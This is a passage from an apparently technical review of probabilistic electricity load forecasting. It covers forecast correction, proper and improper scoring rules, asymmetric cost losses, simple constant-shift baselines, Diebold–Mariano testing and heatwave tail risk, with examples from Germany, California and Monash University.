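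Grid operators in Germany, Poland and New England publish a single day-ahead forecast, which is often biased. The researchers first corrected it with the LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero. They used up to 175 inputs, including the operator's forecasts for all 24 hours, earlier loads and temperature forecasts. The correction cut the mean absolute error by 31% in Germany (from 2,007 to 1,386 MW), 32% in Poland and 68% in New England.

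They then turned both the original and the corrected forecasts into distributions in several ways.

- Historical simulation adds the quantiles of past errors to the point forecast.
- Conformal prediction uses the quantiles of past absolute errors, so its intervals are symmetric around the point forecast.
- Isotonic distributional regression estimates a distribution whose quantiles never fall when the point forecast rises.
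- Quantile regression fits a separate linear formula for each percentile by minimising pinball loss.
- GARCH is a Gaussian model whose variance depends on recent squared errors.
- NGBoost uses decision trees to predict the mean and spread of a Gaussian.
- The additive models, known as GAMLSS, use a normal, Student's *t* or Johnson SU distribution. Student's *t* allows heavy tails, and Johnson SU allows both heavy tails and skew.

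The table gives the average pinball loss in Germany over all 99 percentiles and over the 20 most extreme ones (0.01 to 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.99).

| Method | All: operator's forecast | All: corrected forecast | Extreme: operator's forecast | Extreme: corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 721.2 | 505.5 | 282.0 | 205.8 |
| Conformal prediction | 722.1 | 504.9 | 281.5 | 206.0 |
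| Isotonic distributional regression | 728.4 | 515.4 | 293.0 | 218.8 |
| Quantile regression, point forecast only | 721.7 | 505.4 | 280.3 | 205.6 |
| Quantile regression, all inputs | 537.3 | 497.7 | 217.2 | 201.8 |
| GARCH | 705.9 | 499.3 | 263.3 | **194.8** |
| NGBoost | 571.1 | 506.4 | 246.1 | 220.7 |
| Normal, point forecast only | 720.0 | 505.6 | 284.9 | 205.6 |
| Normal, location varies | 527.7 | 488.2 | 216.3 | 200.0 |
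| Normal, location and spread vary | **525.8** | **484.6** | **212.3** | 195.2 |
| Student's *t*, location varies | 528.7 | 487.9 | 217.7 | 200.9 |
| Student's *t*, location and spread vary | 526.5 | 484.7 | 212.8 | 195.4 |
| Johnson SU, location varies | 529.6 | 488.7 | 217.6 | 201.1 |
| Johnson SU, location and spread vary | 528.0 | 485.9 | 212.8 | 195.5 |

Correcting the point forecast gives the largest improvement, lowering the loss of conformal prediction by 30%. Replacing conformal prediction with the best additive model then lowers the loss by only another 4%. The normal model with varying location and spread has a 2.6% lower loss than quantile regression, even though quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Quantile regression probably uses the data less efficiently because it fits 99 separate formulas instead of two.

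Letting the spread vary improves the normal model by 0.7% over all percentiles and by 2.4% over the extreme ones. Allowing skew doesn't help, and the Johnson SU model is 0.3% worse than the normal one. This agrees with the earlier evidence from Germany, where the longer tail changed sides from year to year. In the reported models, the skew for a given hour is the same every day. Chęć and colleagues also let it depend on the inputs and found no improvement.

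Results elsewhere were similar. With the corrected forecasts, the normal model was best in Poland (118.7) and Student's *t* was best in New England (53.4), but in each market the best versions of all the distributions were within about 0.6% of each other. A skewed distribution may still be worthwhile for single homes, which the study didn't cover.

GARCH has the lowest loss for Germany's extreme percentiles, though the difference from the additive models is not statistically significant. Its published variance formula uses the previous day's error at the same hour. For most hours, that error would not yet be available at 9 a.m., so the result may be too favourable to GARCH.

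Symmetric intervals do badly around a biased forecast. In New England, conformal prediction scored 162.5 with the operator's forecast (lower is better), while historical simulation, which can shift its quantiles to offset the bias, scored 93.9. With the corrected forecast, both scored 55.7.

### Weights that keep a score proper

Load forecasters often want a model to pay for mistakes at peak load more than for mistakes on a quiet night. The obvious approach is to multiply each hour's score by a weight w(y) that rises with the actual load, but the result is improper. Minimising E[w(Y)·S(F, Y)] gives the best forecast for a different distribution, whose density is proportional to w(y)g(y), where g is the true density. If loads above 40,000 MW have a true probability of 5% and their scores count four times, the best forecast gives them a probability of

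4 × 0.05 / (4 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 17%.

The trained model would then overestimate the risk of a peak, for the same reason that weighting squared errors by the actual load raises a point forecast.

The weight can safely depend on anything known before the forecast, such as the hour or the predicted temperature. A summed pinball loss can also give each quantile its own fixed, non-negative weight. The CRPS can likewise weight each threshold z inside the integral, because the true distribution minimises the expected squared term at every threshold separately.

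If the CRPS is computed only over thresholds above 40,000 MW, it stays proper but is no longer strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only below that level get the same score. Wessel and colleagues therefore add this restricted version to the ordinary CRPS. The logarithmic score has a similar variant, the censored likelihood score. For loads above the threshold, it equals −log f(y). For all other loads, it is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability that the load stays below the threshold.

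A penalty on the forecast leaves the true distribution optimal if that distribution also minimizes the penalty. One example is a penalty on miscalibration, the gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The true distribution has no miscalibration, so it incurs no penalty on average in large samples. The penalty isn't a proper score by itself, since a vague forecast can also be perfectly calibrated.

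Wessel and colleagues tested these ideas on wind speeds at 124 UK weather stations. Their simplest model looked well calibrated overall, but its forecast distributions had too light a tail above 12.5 m/s. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS reduced tail miscalibration by 45% and worsened the ordinary CRPS by only 0.09%. Penalizing tail miscalibration directly reduced it by 65%, but worsened the CRPS by 4.8% and nearly tripled overall miscalibration. A Gaussian-like model has few parameters, so improving its fit in the tail can easily worsen its fit elsewhere.

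### Unequal penalties within proper scores

All proper scores give the true distribution the best expected score, but they can rank incorrect forecasts differently. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove that many proper scores penalise too much spread and too little spread unequally.

Suppose that the true distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. Compared with the true distribution, a forecast with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW adds 0.32 to the expected logarithmic score, and one with 500 MW adds 0.81. Under the CRPS, the wide forecast is the worse one, adding 92 MW while the narrow one adds 46 MW. The expected excess in the CRPS is ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz, which stays the same if F and G change places and doubles if both distributions become twice as wide. Forecasting double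 the true spread therefore adds exactly twice as much to the expected CRPS as forecasting half of it, whatever the shape of the distribution.

This can affect the choice between models. Among ten leading forecasters of US Covid-19 deaths, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS.

The CRPS penalises equal shifts upwards and downwards by the same amount, even if the distribution is skewed. The logarithmic score does so only for symmetric distributions. If the skewed forecast from the evening example is the true distribution, moving it up by 500 MW adds 0.18 to the expected logarithmic score and moving it down by 500 MW adds 0.15. The score therefore penalises a forecast that is too low slightly less, although the long tail lies among the high loads. These differences come from the formulas and do not reflect the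 cost of a shortage, so choosing between proper scores is a poor way to express unequal costs.

The differences between scores can matter when conditions change. Suppose a forecaster must choose one Gaussian spread for next summer, and the true spread is equally likely to be double or half the usual one. The best choice under the logarithmic score is 46% wider than usual, because that score heavily penalises overly narrow forecasts.

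### A reward for wider intervals

Neural networks often produce intervals that are too narrow, and training on the CRPS may add to the problem. Baviera and Manzoni (2024), in *Tailoring the Tails*, counter this with a loss that rewards width. For a Gaussian forecast with standard deviation σ, it is

CRPS − λ(√2 − 1)σ/√π,

where the modeller chooses λ between 0 and 1.

This loss is improper for any λ above 0. If the true standard deviation is s, the expected loss of a forecast with the correct mean is

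√(2/π)·√(σ² + s²) − kσ/√π, where k = 1 + (√2 − 1)λ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ²/s² = k²/(2 − k²). The best σ equals s when λ = 0 and exceeds s when λ is positive, but the mean is unaffected.

Baviera and Manzoni trained a recurrent network on hourly New England load from 2008 to 2011 and tested it on 2012, repeating the training ten times. The table compares their results with the excess width that the formula predicts for Gaussian errors.

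| Loss | Predicted excess width | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 95% interval | Average pinball loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0% | 89.3% | 93.7% | 107.5 |
| CRPS | 0% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 104.2 |
| λ = 0.10 | 9% | 90.7% | 94.7% | 103.9 |
| λ = 0.15 | 14% | 91.9% | 95.4% | 103.8 |
| λ = 0.30 | 31% | 95.0% | 97.1% | 105.3 |

The network trained on the CRPS had lower coverage than the one trained on the logarithmic score, as Buchweitz and colleagues' results would suggest. With λ = 0.10, coverage was close to the target and the pinball loss was slightly lower. Widening the original intervals by 9% would raise the coverage of the 90% interval from 87.9% to about 90.9%, very close to the observed 90.7%.

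An improper loss can therefore improve forecasts, because its bias offsets an existing error. But the best λ depends on how overconfident the network is, and the published comparison of λ values uses the test year. A forecaster would have to choose λ on earlier data and hope the overconfidence stays the same. The reward also widens a Gaussian equally on both sides, so it can't correct a tail that is too short on only one side.

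### Penalties on bias and over-forecasting

Hong and Lee combine pinball losses for the 0.025, 0.5 and 0.975 quantiles, with weights of 4, 1 and 4. This sum is proper for those three quantiles. To stop the median forecast from drifting upwards, they add two penalties at 24 hours ahead:

λ₁ · max(0, b − b_max) + λ₂ · max(0, r − r_max).

Here b is the average amount by which the median forecast exceeds the actual load, and r is the share of forecasts that are too high, smoothed to make it differentiable for training. The limits b_max and r_max set how much b and r are tolerated, and b_max is zero by default.

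If r_max is at least 50%, the penalty on r does no harm apart from small effects of the smoothing, because the true median is too high half the time. An r_max below 50% would push the forecast below the median.

The penalty on b is harmless if the load distribution is symmetric or has a long upper tail, since the median is then usually no higher than the mean. With a long lower tail, the median can exceed the mean. Even a perfect median forecast is then too high on average and incurs a penalty, which makes the combined loss improper. California's day-ahead errors in 2010 had a long lower tail, which would put the median about 60 MW above the mean. That gap is too small to matter much, and setting b_max to 60 MW would remove the problem.

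Noise may matter more. If training estimates b from small batches, the estimate will be positive about half the time even when the true bias is zero. Each positive estimate pushes the forecast down, but negative estimates don't push it back up.

The table shows results for four networks, with the reserve needed for 99.5% coverage as a percentage of the forecast.

| Network | Forecasts too high: MSE | Quantiles | Quantiles and penalties | Reserve: MSE | Quantiles | Quantiles and penalties |
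|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba | 56.5% | 66.0% | 68.8% | 16.3% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| PowerMamba | 61.6% | 65.4% | 93.8% | 12.9% | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | 55.1% | 63.8% | 35.7% | 14.9% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| iTransformer | 49.4% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 15.2% |

The penalties reduced the share of high forecasts for only two of the four networks, and they overcorrected Mamba-ProbTSF, whose mean error (actual minus forecast) went from −355 to +326 MW. For S-Mamba, the average over-forecast rose from 405 to 508 MW, although the penalty should reduce it. Impropriety can't explain this increase, because the penalties only push forecasts down. Training may have been unstable, or load may have been lower relative to the inputs in the test period than in the training period.

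### One distribution for many users

The main alternative to all these adjustments, and to a tilted point forecast, is to train the model on a proper score and publish the forecast distribution. Each user can then take the a/(a + b) quantile, where *a* and *b* are that user's costs per megawatt of shortfall and surplus.

Hong and Lee use their own forecasts this way, choosing a quantile only after training. For 2025, they estimate from market prices that a shortfall in California cost 0.78 times as much as a surplus, which gives the 0.439 quantile. The ratio was 0.71 in Pacific Gas and Electric's area, so price differences alone could lead two buyers in the same state to want different forecasts.

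The table applies three such choices to the two evening forecasts above.

| User | Quantile | Skewed forecast (MW) | Gaussian forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader facing California's average prices in 2025 | 0.439 | 29,576 | 29,800 |
| Retailer whose shortfalls cost three times as much as surpluses | 0.75 | 30,546 | 30,877 |
| Operator covering 99.5% of cases | 0.995 | 35,240 | 33,349 |

A forecast biased to suit any one of these users would mislead the other two. When a price changes, a user with the full distribution can move to a new quantile the same day. Forecasters can also check a published distribution against actual loads. About 75% of loads should fall below its 0.75 quantile, and if they don't, the error is in the forecast, not in anyone's estimate of costs.

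Users should judge a probabilistic forecast at the quantiles they need. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) found in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* that choosing a model by the coverage of the quantiles used in trading was most profitable for one trading strategy.

### When a published distribution falls short

A wrong distribution harms the operator in the table most. If the skewed forecast is the true one, the Gaussian's 0.995 quantile is 1,891 MW too low, and the load exceeds it in 2.4% of hours instead of 0.5%. The Gaussian's average CRPS barely reflected this error. A model trained directly on pinball loss for the 0.995 quantile could avoid it, which is a good reason to match the loss to the decision when the assumed distribution may be wrong.

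Direct training is also difficult, because only about 44 hours a year exceed the 0.995 quantile. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (Browell and Fasiolo, 2021) addresses this by using quantile regression for the centre of the distribution and a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes, for the tails. The paper forecasts net load (consumption minus local generation) in regions of Great Britain. Letting the tails vary with the inputs reduced the total reserve needed for a given risk and identified risky periods that other methods missed.

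Even a well-designed tail can fail in conditions that are rare in the training data. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* notes that calibration deteriorates severely in extreme weather, which is often when an operator most needs the upper quantiles. Forecasters can recalibrate afterwards. For example, if the nominal 0.95 quantile has covered only 92% of past loads, they can use a higher one instead. This works poorly if the past data contain few heatwaves. However, a tilted point forecast relies on the same scarce data, and its users can't see how uncertain it is.

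The other objection is that many procedures accept only one number per hour. California's day-ahead market, for instance, requires hourly schedules by 10 a.m. the day before. A forecaster can still predict a distribution and submit one of its quantiles, but someone has to choose the quantile and take responsibility for it. If an operator publishes only the chosen number, other users can't tell whether it is a mean, a median or a cautious upper estimate.

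A battery operator needs to know how likely load is to stay high for several hours in a row, which can't be calculated from separate quantiles for each hour.

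## Testing a custom loss against simpler corrections

Forecasters can often get most of the benefit of a custom loss by training on mean squared error (MSE) and correcting the forecasts afterwards. If the errors have the same distribution in every hour, adding one constant to the MSE forecasts gives the same result as retraining on a pinball loss, apart from estimation error. A fair test therefore compares the cost of errors from the custom loss with the cost of errors from corrected MSE forecasts, using new data. One year of data is usually enough to measure average costs, but it contains few independent examples of severe shortfalls.

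### Why a model does best on its own loss

Training selects the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. So when two losses select different parameters for the same model, each version does worse than the other on the loss it was not trained with. With enough training data, the same usually holds on new data.

In the earlier example with Gaussian errors and three-to-one costs, raising the forecast by 574 MW increased the RMSE by 21% and cut the expected cost by 20%. Any forecast of the 0.75 quantile would have a higher RMSE, so the increase is not evidence against the asymmetric loss. The lower pinball loss is only weak evidence for it, because it shows that training worked but not that shortfalls cost three times as much as surpluses or that the model needed retraining.

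The choice of error measure can determine which forecaster looks best. In Gneiting's simulation, the "optimist" had by far the worst squared error but the lowest error relative to the forecast, at 0.87 against 0.97 for the statistician.

Sometimes a model improves on a measure that its new loss did not target. After Hong and Lee trained the S-Mamba network further on pinball losses, its percentage error fell from 4.42% to 3.63%. The additional training may explain part of the drop, so a fair comparison would train the MSE version for just as long.

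### Removing the bias by hour

The simplest baseline adds the average past error for each hour to the MSE forecast. Without this baseline, a custom loss that raises all forecasts may seem better only because it removes a bias. Germany's official forecasts were 656 MW too low on average from 2017 to 2019, so many losses that favour higher forecasts would have seemed to help.

Möbius and colleagues corrected these forecasts using only their past errors. They averaged the previous year's errors for each of the 168 hours of the week, then used a small time-series model to predict the remaining error from recent ones. This reduced the RMSE by 21% and the MSE by 38%. Removing the overall mean error would have reduced the MSE by only 9%, even if they had known it in advance.

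Corrections can also make forecasts worse. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) corrected official day-ahead load forecasts for seven European zones. In Denmark, where the official forecast was most accurate, one correction model raised the MSE by 102% and another by 85%.

They limited this risk by taking a weighted average of the original forecast and two corrected versions. Once each day's outcome was known, they reduced the weight of versions with large recent losses and rescaled the weights to add up to one. The combination lowered the average MSE in all seven zones, by almost nothing to 57%. A forecaster could use the same method with a cost-based loss, keeping the uncorrected forecast in the average.

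### Adding the cheapest constant

Another baseline adds a constant c to every MSE forecast. If a megawatt of shortfall costs a and a megawatt of surplus costs b, the best constant is the a/(a + b) quantile of the errors (load minus forecast), for the same reason that the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the a/(a + b) quantile of the load. If shortfall costs three times as much as surplus, a forecaster with a year of 8,760 hourly errors can sort them from lowest to highest and use the 6,570th. This also removes any constant bias and doesn't require a formula for the error distribution.

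*Minimizing the expected value of the asymmetric loss* gives formulas for unbiased Gaussian and Laplace errors. With errors defined as actual minus forecast, and a greater than b, they are

Gaussian: c = σ√2 · erf⁻¹((a − b)/(a + b))

Laplace: c = s · log((a + b)/(2b)),

where σ is the standard deviation, s is the Laplace scale and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. These constants equal the shifts that the pinball loss produced in the earlier examples.

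*Inequality for the variance of an asymmetric loss* (Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Hori, 2023) extends the result to any symmetric error density that never rises with distance from zero. The motivating case is a buyer who buys electricity based on a forecast and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The paper proves that when the costs are unequal, the best constant reduces the variance of the cost as well as its average. In the Gaussian example with costs of $30 and $10, the standard deviation of the hourly cost falls from about $13,330 to $8,650. The proof does not cover skewed errors.

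A custom loss can beat an uncorrected least-squares forecast and still perform poorly. In an example from *Application-Driven Learning* (2021), demand is 2 MWh half the time and zero otherwise, scheduled generation costs $10 per MWh, and unmet demand costs $100 per MWh. The least-squares forecast of 1 MWh costs $60 on average. A custom loss that produced a forecast of 1.1 MWh would reduce the average cost to $56, but the best constant forecast, 2 MWh, costs only $20.

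### When one constant is enough

If the errors have the same shape and spread for all inputs, each quantile of the load differs from its mean by a fixed amount. A flexible model retrained on pinball loss would then learn the MSE forecast plus a constant.

Adding a constant to an MSE model's forecasts may even work better than training on pinball loss when data are limited. For a linear model with Gaussian errors, the variance of the estimated effects of temperature and other inputs is 1.9 times as high with the 0.75 pinball loss as with squared error. For the 0.995 quantile, the ratio is about 24. Shifting the MSE model's forecasts avoids that loss of precision, although the forecaster still has to estimate the shift.

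A single constant correction is no longer enough when the spread of the errors changes. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 400 MW in half the hours and 1,200 MW in the rest, and the costs are again $30 and $10.

| Correction | Shift in calm hours (MW) | Shift in volatile hours (MW) | Average cost per hour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $12,770 | |
| One constant | 431 | 431 | $10,760 | 16% |
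| Separate shifts | 270 | 809 | $10,170 | 20% |

The single constant achieves about three-quarters of the possible saving, but load exceeds the shifted forecast in 14% of calm hours and 36% of volatile ones, instead of 25% of each.

If the volatility of the errors depends on the hour of day, adding a separate constant to the forecast for each of the 24 hours is enough. If it depends on the weather, the shift can be a multiple of a predicted standard deviation. If the shape of the error distribution also changes, the natural baseline is the a/(a + b) quantile of a probabilistic forecast trained on a proper score. A custom loss is most justified when none of these corrections fits the costs, for example because the cost of an error depends on whether a power line is at capacity. It may also help a rigid model that cannot represent both the mean and the required quantile.

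### Forecast accuracy and cost at Monash University

In *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, Abolghasemi and Bean (2022) studied a competition in which a more accurate forecast didn't always lead to a lower cost. Entrants forecast the demand of six buildings and the output of six solar installations at Monash University in Australia for every 15 minutes of November 2020. They then used the forecasts to schedule classes and batteries.

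The cost was the price of the electricity plus a peak charge of 0.005 times the square of the month's highest net load in kilowatts. If that peak rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kW, the peak charge rises from $5,000 to $6,050. One badly forecast quarter-hour can therefore affect the cost more than hundreds of ordinary ones, and a loss that averages separate errors can't capture this effect.

The researchers fed six entries and two newer models, LGBM2 and LGBM_Opt, into the same scheduling program. The errors below are for total demand minus solar output.

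| Forecast | Mean absolute error (kW) | Average under-forecast (kW) | Average over-forecast (kW) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBM2 | 59 | 17 | 42 | 34,216 |
| LGBM_Opt | 68 | 57 | 10 | 34,233 |
| Bean | 78 | 71 | 7 | 34,252 |
| EVERGi | 90 | 85 | 4 | 34,282 |
| Abolghasemi | 82 | 73 | 10 | 35,003 |
| SZU | 68 | 58 | 10 | 35,040 |
| Stratigakos | 94 | 88 | 6 | 35,101 |
| FRESNO | 102 | 96 | 6 | 35,464 |

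SZU's forecast was much more accurate than EVERGi's but led to costs $758 higher. Abolghasemi and Bean report a correlation of 0.90 between mean absolute error and cost, but that figure includes a perfect forecast, which led to a cost of $32,494. Among the eight real forecasts, the correlation is about 0.60.

Cost had a correlation of 0.80 with the average under-forecast and 0.08 with the average over-forecast. This is weak evidence that under-forecasts were more expensive, because seven of the eight forecasts were mostly too low and there was little evidence about over-forecasts. When Abolghasemi and Bean instead used the actual values, raised or lowered by fixed percentages, as forecasts, forecasting too high usually cost more than forecasting too low.

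| Size of error | Cost when too low ($) | Cost when too high ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32,514 | 32,715 |
| 20% | 32,646 | 33,229 |
| 30% | 32,920 | 33,331 |
| 40% | 33,842 | 33,815 |
| 50% | 34,204 | 36,338 |

A uniform percentage error leaves the peaks at the right times, so the scheduler can still avoid them. Real errors may shift the peaks and prevent this. The solver may also have affected the results. For all but one forecast, it could not rule out a schedule 3% to 10% cheaper, even with a week to run. The schedules for the eight real forecasts differ in cost by less than 4%, so some of the forecasts' ranking may be due to the solver.

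Abolghasemi and Bean also tried to build a better error measure by adding the mean error and the mean cubed error to squared error. They chose the two weights that gave the highest correlation with cost, and both weights penalised under-forecasts. The correlation was 0.88 for the competition forecasts, no better than that of mean absolute error. They then derived a straight-line correction for the forecasts but did not run the scheduler on the corrected values, so its effect on cost is unknown.

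Bean's competition entry dealt with under-forecasts by changing the schedule instead. His program stopped batteries from charging during weekday working hours, when an unexpectedly high load could set an expensive new peak. He chose this rule from several he had tried on October's data. A cautious decision rule like this is another baseline that a custom loss should beat.

### Setting up a fair test

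A forecaster should fix the costs, the baselines and the main measure before looking at the test period. The loss can still change during the test if it follows an update rule set in advance, such as "use the previous 12 months of errors". Each method should get the same inputs and a similar amount of tuning.

In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster trains on data up to a certain date, forecasts the following period, then moves the date forward and repeats, which imitates live use. Hong and Lee started with 180 days of history, retrained every 90 days and made one forecast per day, which gave 477 forecasts for California. They used this procedure to compare networks, but they compared losses on a single fixed split, so their findings about inflated forecasts come from one test period.

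At each origin, the forecaster may use only the loads known by then. The version of the data matters too. European operators report a provisional load within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. Kim and colleagues found that the two differed by an average of 0.6% in Hungary and 9.4% in Italy. The 574 MW shift in the example is only about 2% of California's average load in 2010, so revisions could easily exceed it. When Kim and colleagues trained their corrections on provisional loads and tested them on settled ones, the forecasts improved in only four of the seven zones.

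The results should show costs by hour and season as well as overall. Möbius and colleagues used their corrected load forecasts in a model of German electricity prices. The correction reduced the MSE of the load forecasts by 38%, but the MSE of the price forecasts by only 1.75%. From 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., much better load forecasts made almost no difference to the price forecasts. A custom loss might likewise improve forecasts for many hours in which errors cost little.

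### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the difference between two forecasts is larger than chance would explain. For each day t, let dₜ be the cost of the custom-loss forecast minus the cost of the baseline. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2 Σ wₖγₖ.

Here d̄ is the average of n daily differences, γ₀ is their variance, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. The weights wₖ shrink as k grows. If the two forecasts are equally good, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

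The covariances matter because one forecast can do better for several days in a row during a heatwave. Suppose a custom loss saves $2,300 per day over a year, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of $20,000. The test statistic is −2.20 if the days are treated as independent, which is significant. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation decays geometrically as days get further apart, the statistic is −1.61 and the saving is no longer significant.

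Treating hours as independent is worse, because a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hourly differences would make the statistic 4.4 times too large. Price forecasters have dealt with this correlation in several ways. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) averages the losses within each day and checks the results by resampling whole weeks. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) includes covariances up to seven days apart to allow for weekly patterns.

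*A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) tests each hour of the day separately and doesn't correct for autocorrelation, because each forecast looks only one day ahead. Omitting the correction may be too optimistic for load if both models misjudge the same hot spell for days. Even if the forecasts are equally good, 24 hourly tests at the 5% level will produce about one false positive on average, so a forecaster should either adjust for the number of tests or base the main conclusion on total daily cost.

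The test compares two particular sets of forecasts. Neural networks can give different results when training starts from different random values, so the forecaster should repeat the training several times.

### Only 44 hours a year

The worst 0.5% of hours in a year amounts to about 44 hours, which may come from only a few weather events. Hong and Lee cite a heatwave from 4 to 12 July 2024, when California's official day-ahead forecasts had an average percentage error of 4.55% and one forecast of peak load was wrong by 3,211 MW. Those nine days contain 216 hours, so all 44 of the year's worst hours could fall within them.

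Suppose an operator's reserve is exactly right, so that load exceeds the forecast plus reserve in 0.5% of hours in the long run. If the hours were independent, a year would usually contain between 31 and 57 such shortfalls. If the shortfalls come in blocks of six hours, the range is roughly 12 to 76. A one-year test could easily make a good method look bad or a bad one look good. A test with one forecast per day is even less reliable, because 477 days provide only two or three errors beyond the 99.5th percentile at any given lead time.

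Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, show how to allow for such clusters when fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the tail. Clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated tail shape by

1 + 2 Σ Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the probability that the hour i hours after an extreme one is also extreme. If this probability is 0.8 after one hour, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and zero, the variance is five times as large. The 44 hours then carry as much information about the tail's shape as about nine independent ones. Carl and colleagues apply their method to Swiss electricity demand, among other data.

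Changing the loss function cannot make up for heatwaves missing from the data. A forecaster can at least report how many separate events produced a result, and recalculate the saving without the largest one. If the saving disappears, the test mostly measured how the two methods handled one week of weather.

### When demand changes

More years of data include more extreme events, but the older events may no longer be relevant. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) describes sudden changes in load in Alberta, Canada, during the pandemic and wildfires, and a gradual decline linked to rooftop solar panels. California now has more than 17 GW of small-scale solar, according to Hong and Lee. These panels lower the midday load the grid must supply, and the effect grows as people install more of them.

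Forecast bias can change just as quickly. *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions of Renewable Generation* (2026) reports a large bias in forecasts of Texas renewable generation that varied from year to year between 2023 and 2025. The paper corrects it with a separate regression for each calendar year, which a forecaster could not have fitted until the year was over.

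The mean error of Germany's load forecasts fell by about 1,100 MW from 2016 to 2017, so a correction fitted to 2016 was outdated a year later. Assuming Gaussian errors and a three-to-one cost ratio between shortfalls and surpluses, the best constant correction was about 2,960 MW for 2016 and 1,620 MW for 2017. Using the 2016 constant in 2017 would have cost 24% more than using the 2017 constant, but 17% less than making no correction. If shortfalls and surpluses had cost the same, removing the 2016 bias would have made the 2017 forecasts 16% more expensive than leaving them uncorrected.

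Möbius and colleagues ran into this problem with their one-year window. The 2016 errors made their corrected forecasts 229 MW too high on average in 2017. A three-month window reduced that bias but gave less accurate forecasts overall.

A constant is easy to update, because the forecaster only needs to calculate one quantile of recent errors. Updating a custom loss means estimating its shape or costs again and retraining the model. Many forecasters retrain regularly anyway. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026), for example, retrains the models for two of its three data sets every month. But retraining on new data with an old loss keeps the old assumptions about errors or costs, so the forecaster must check those separately. Recent loads can show whether the forecast still matches its target quantile, but a change in the cost ratio will appear only in prices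 and operating records.
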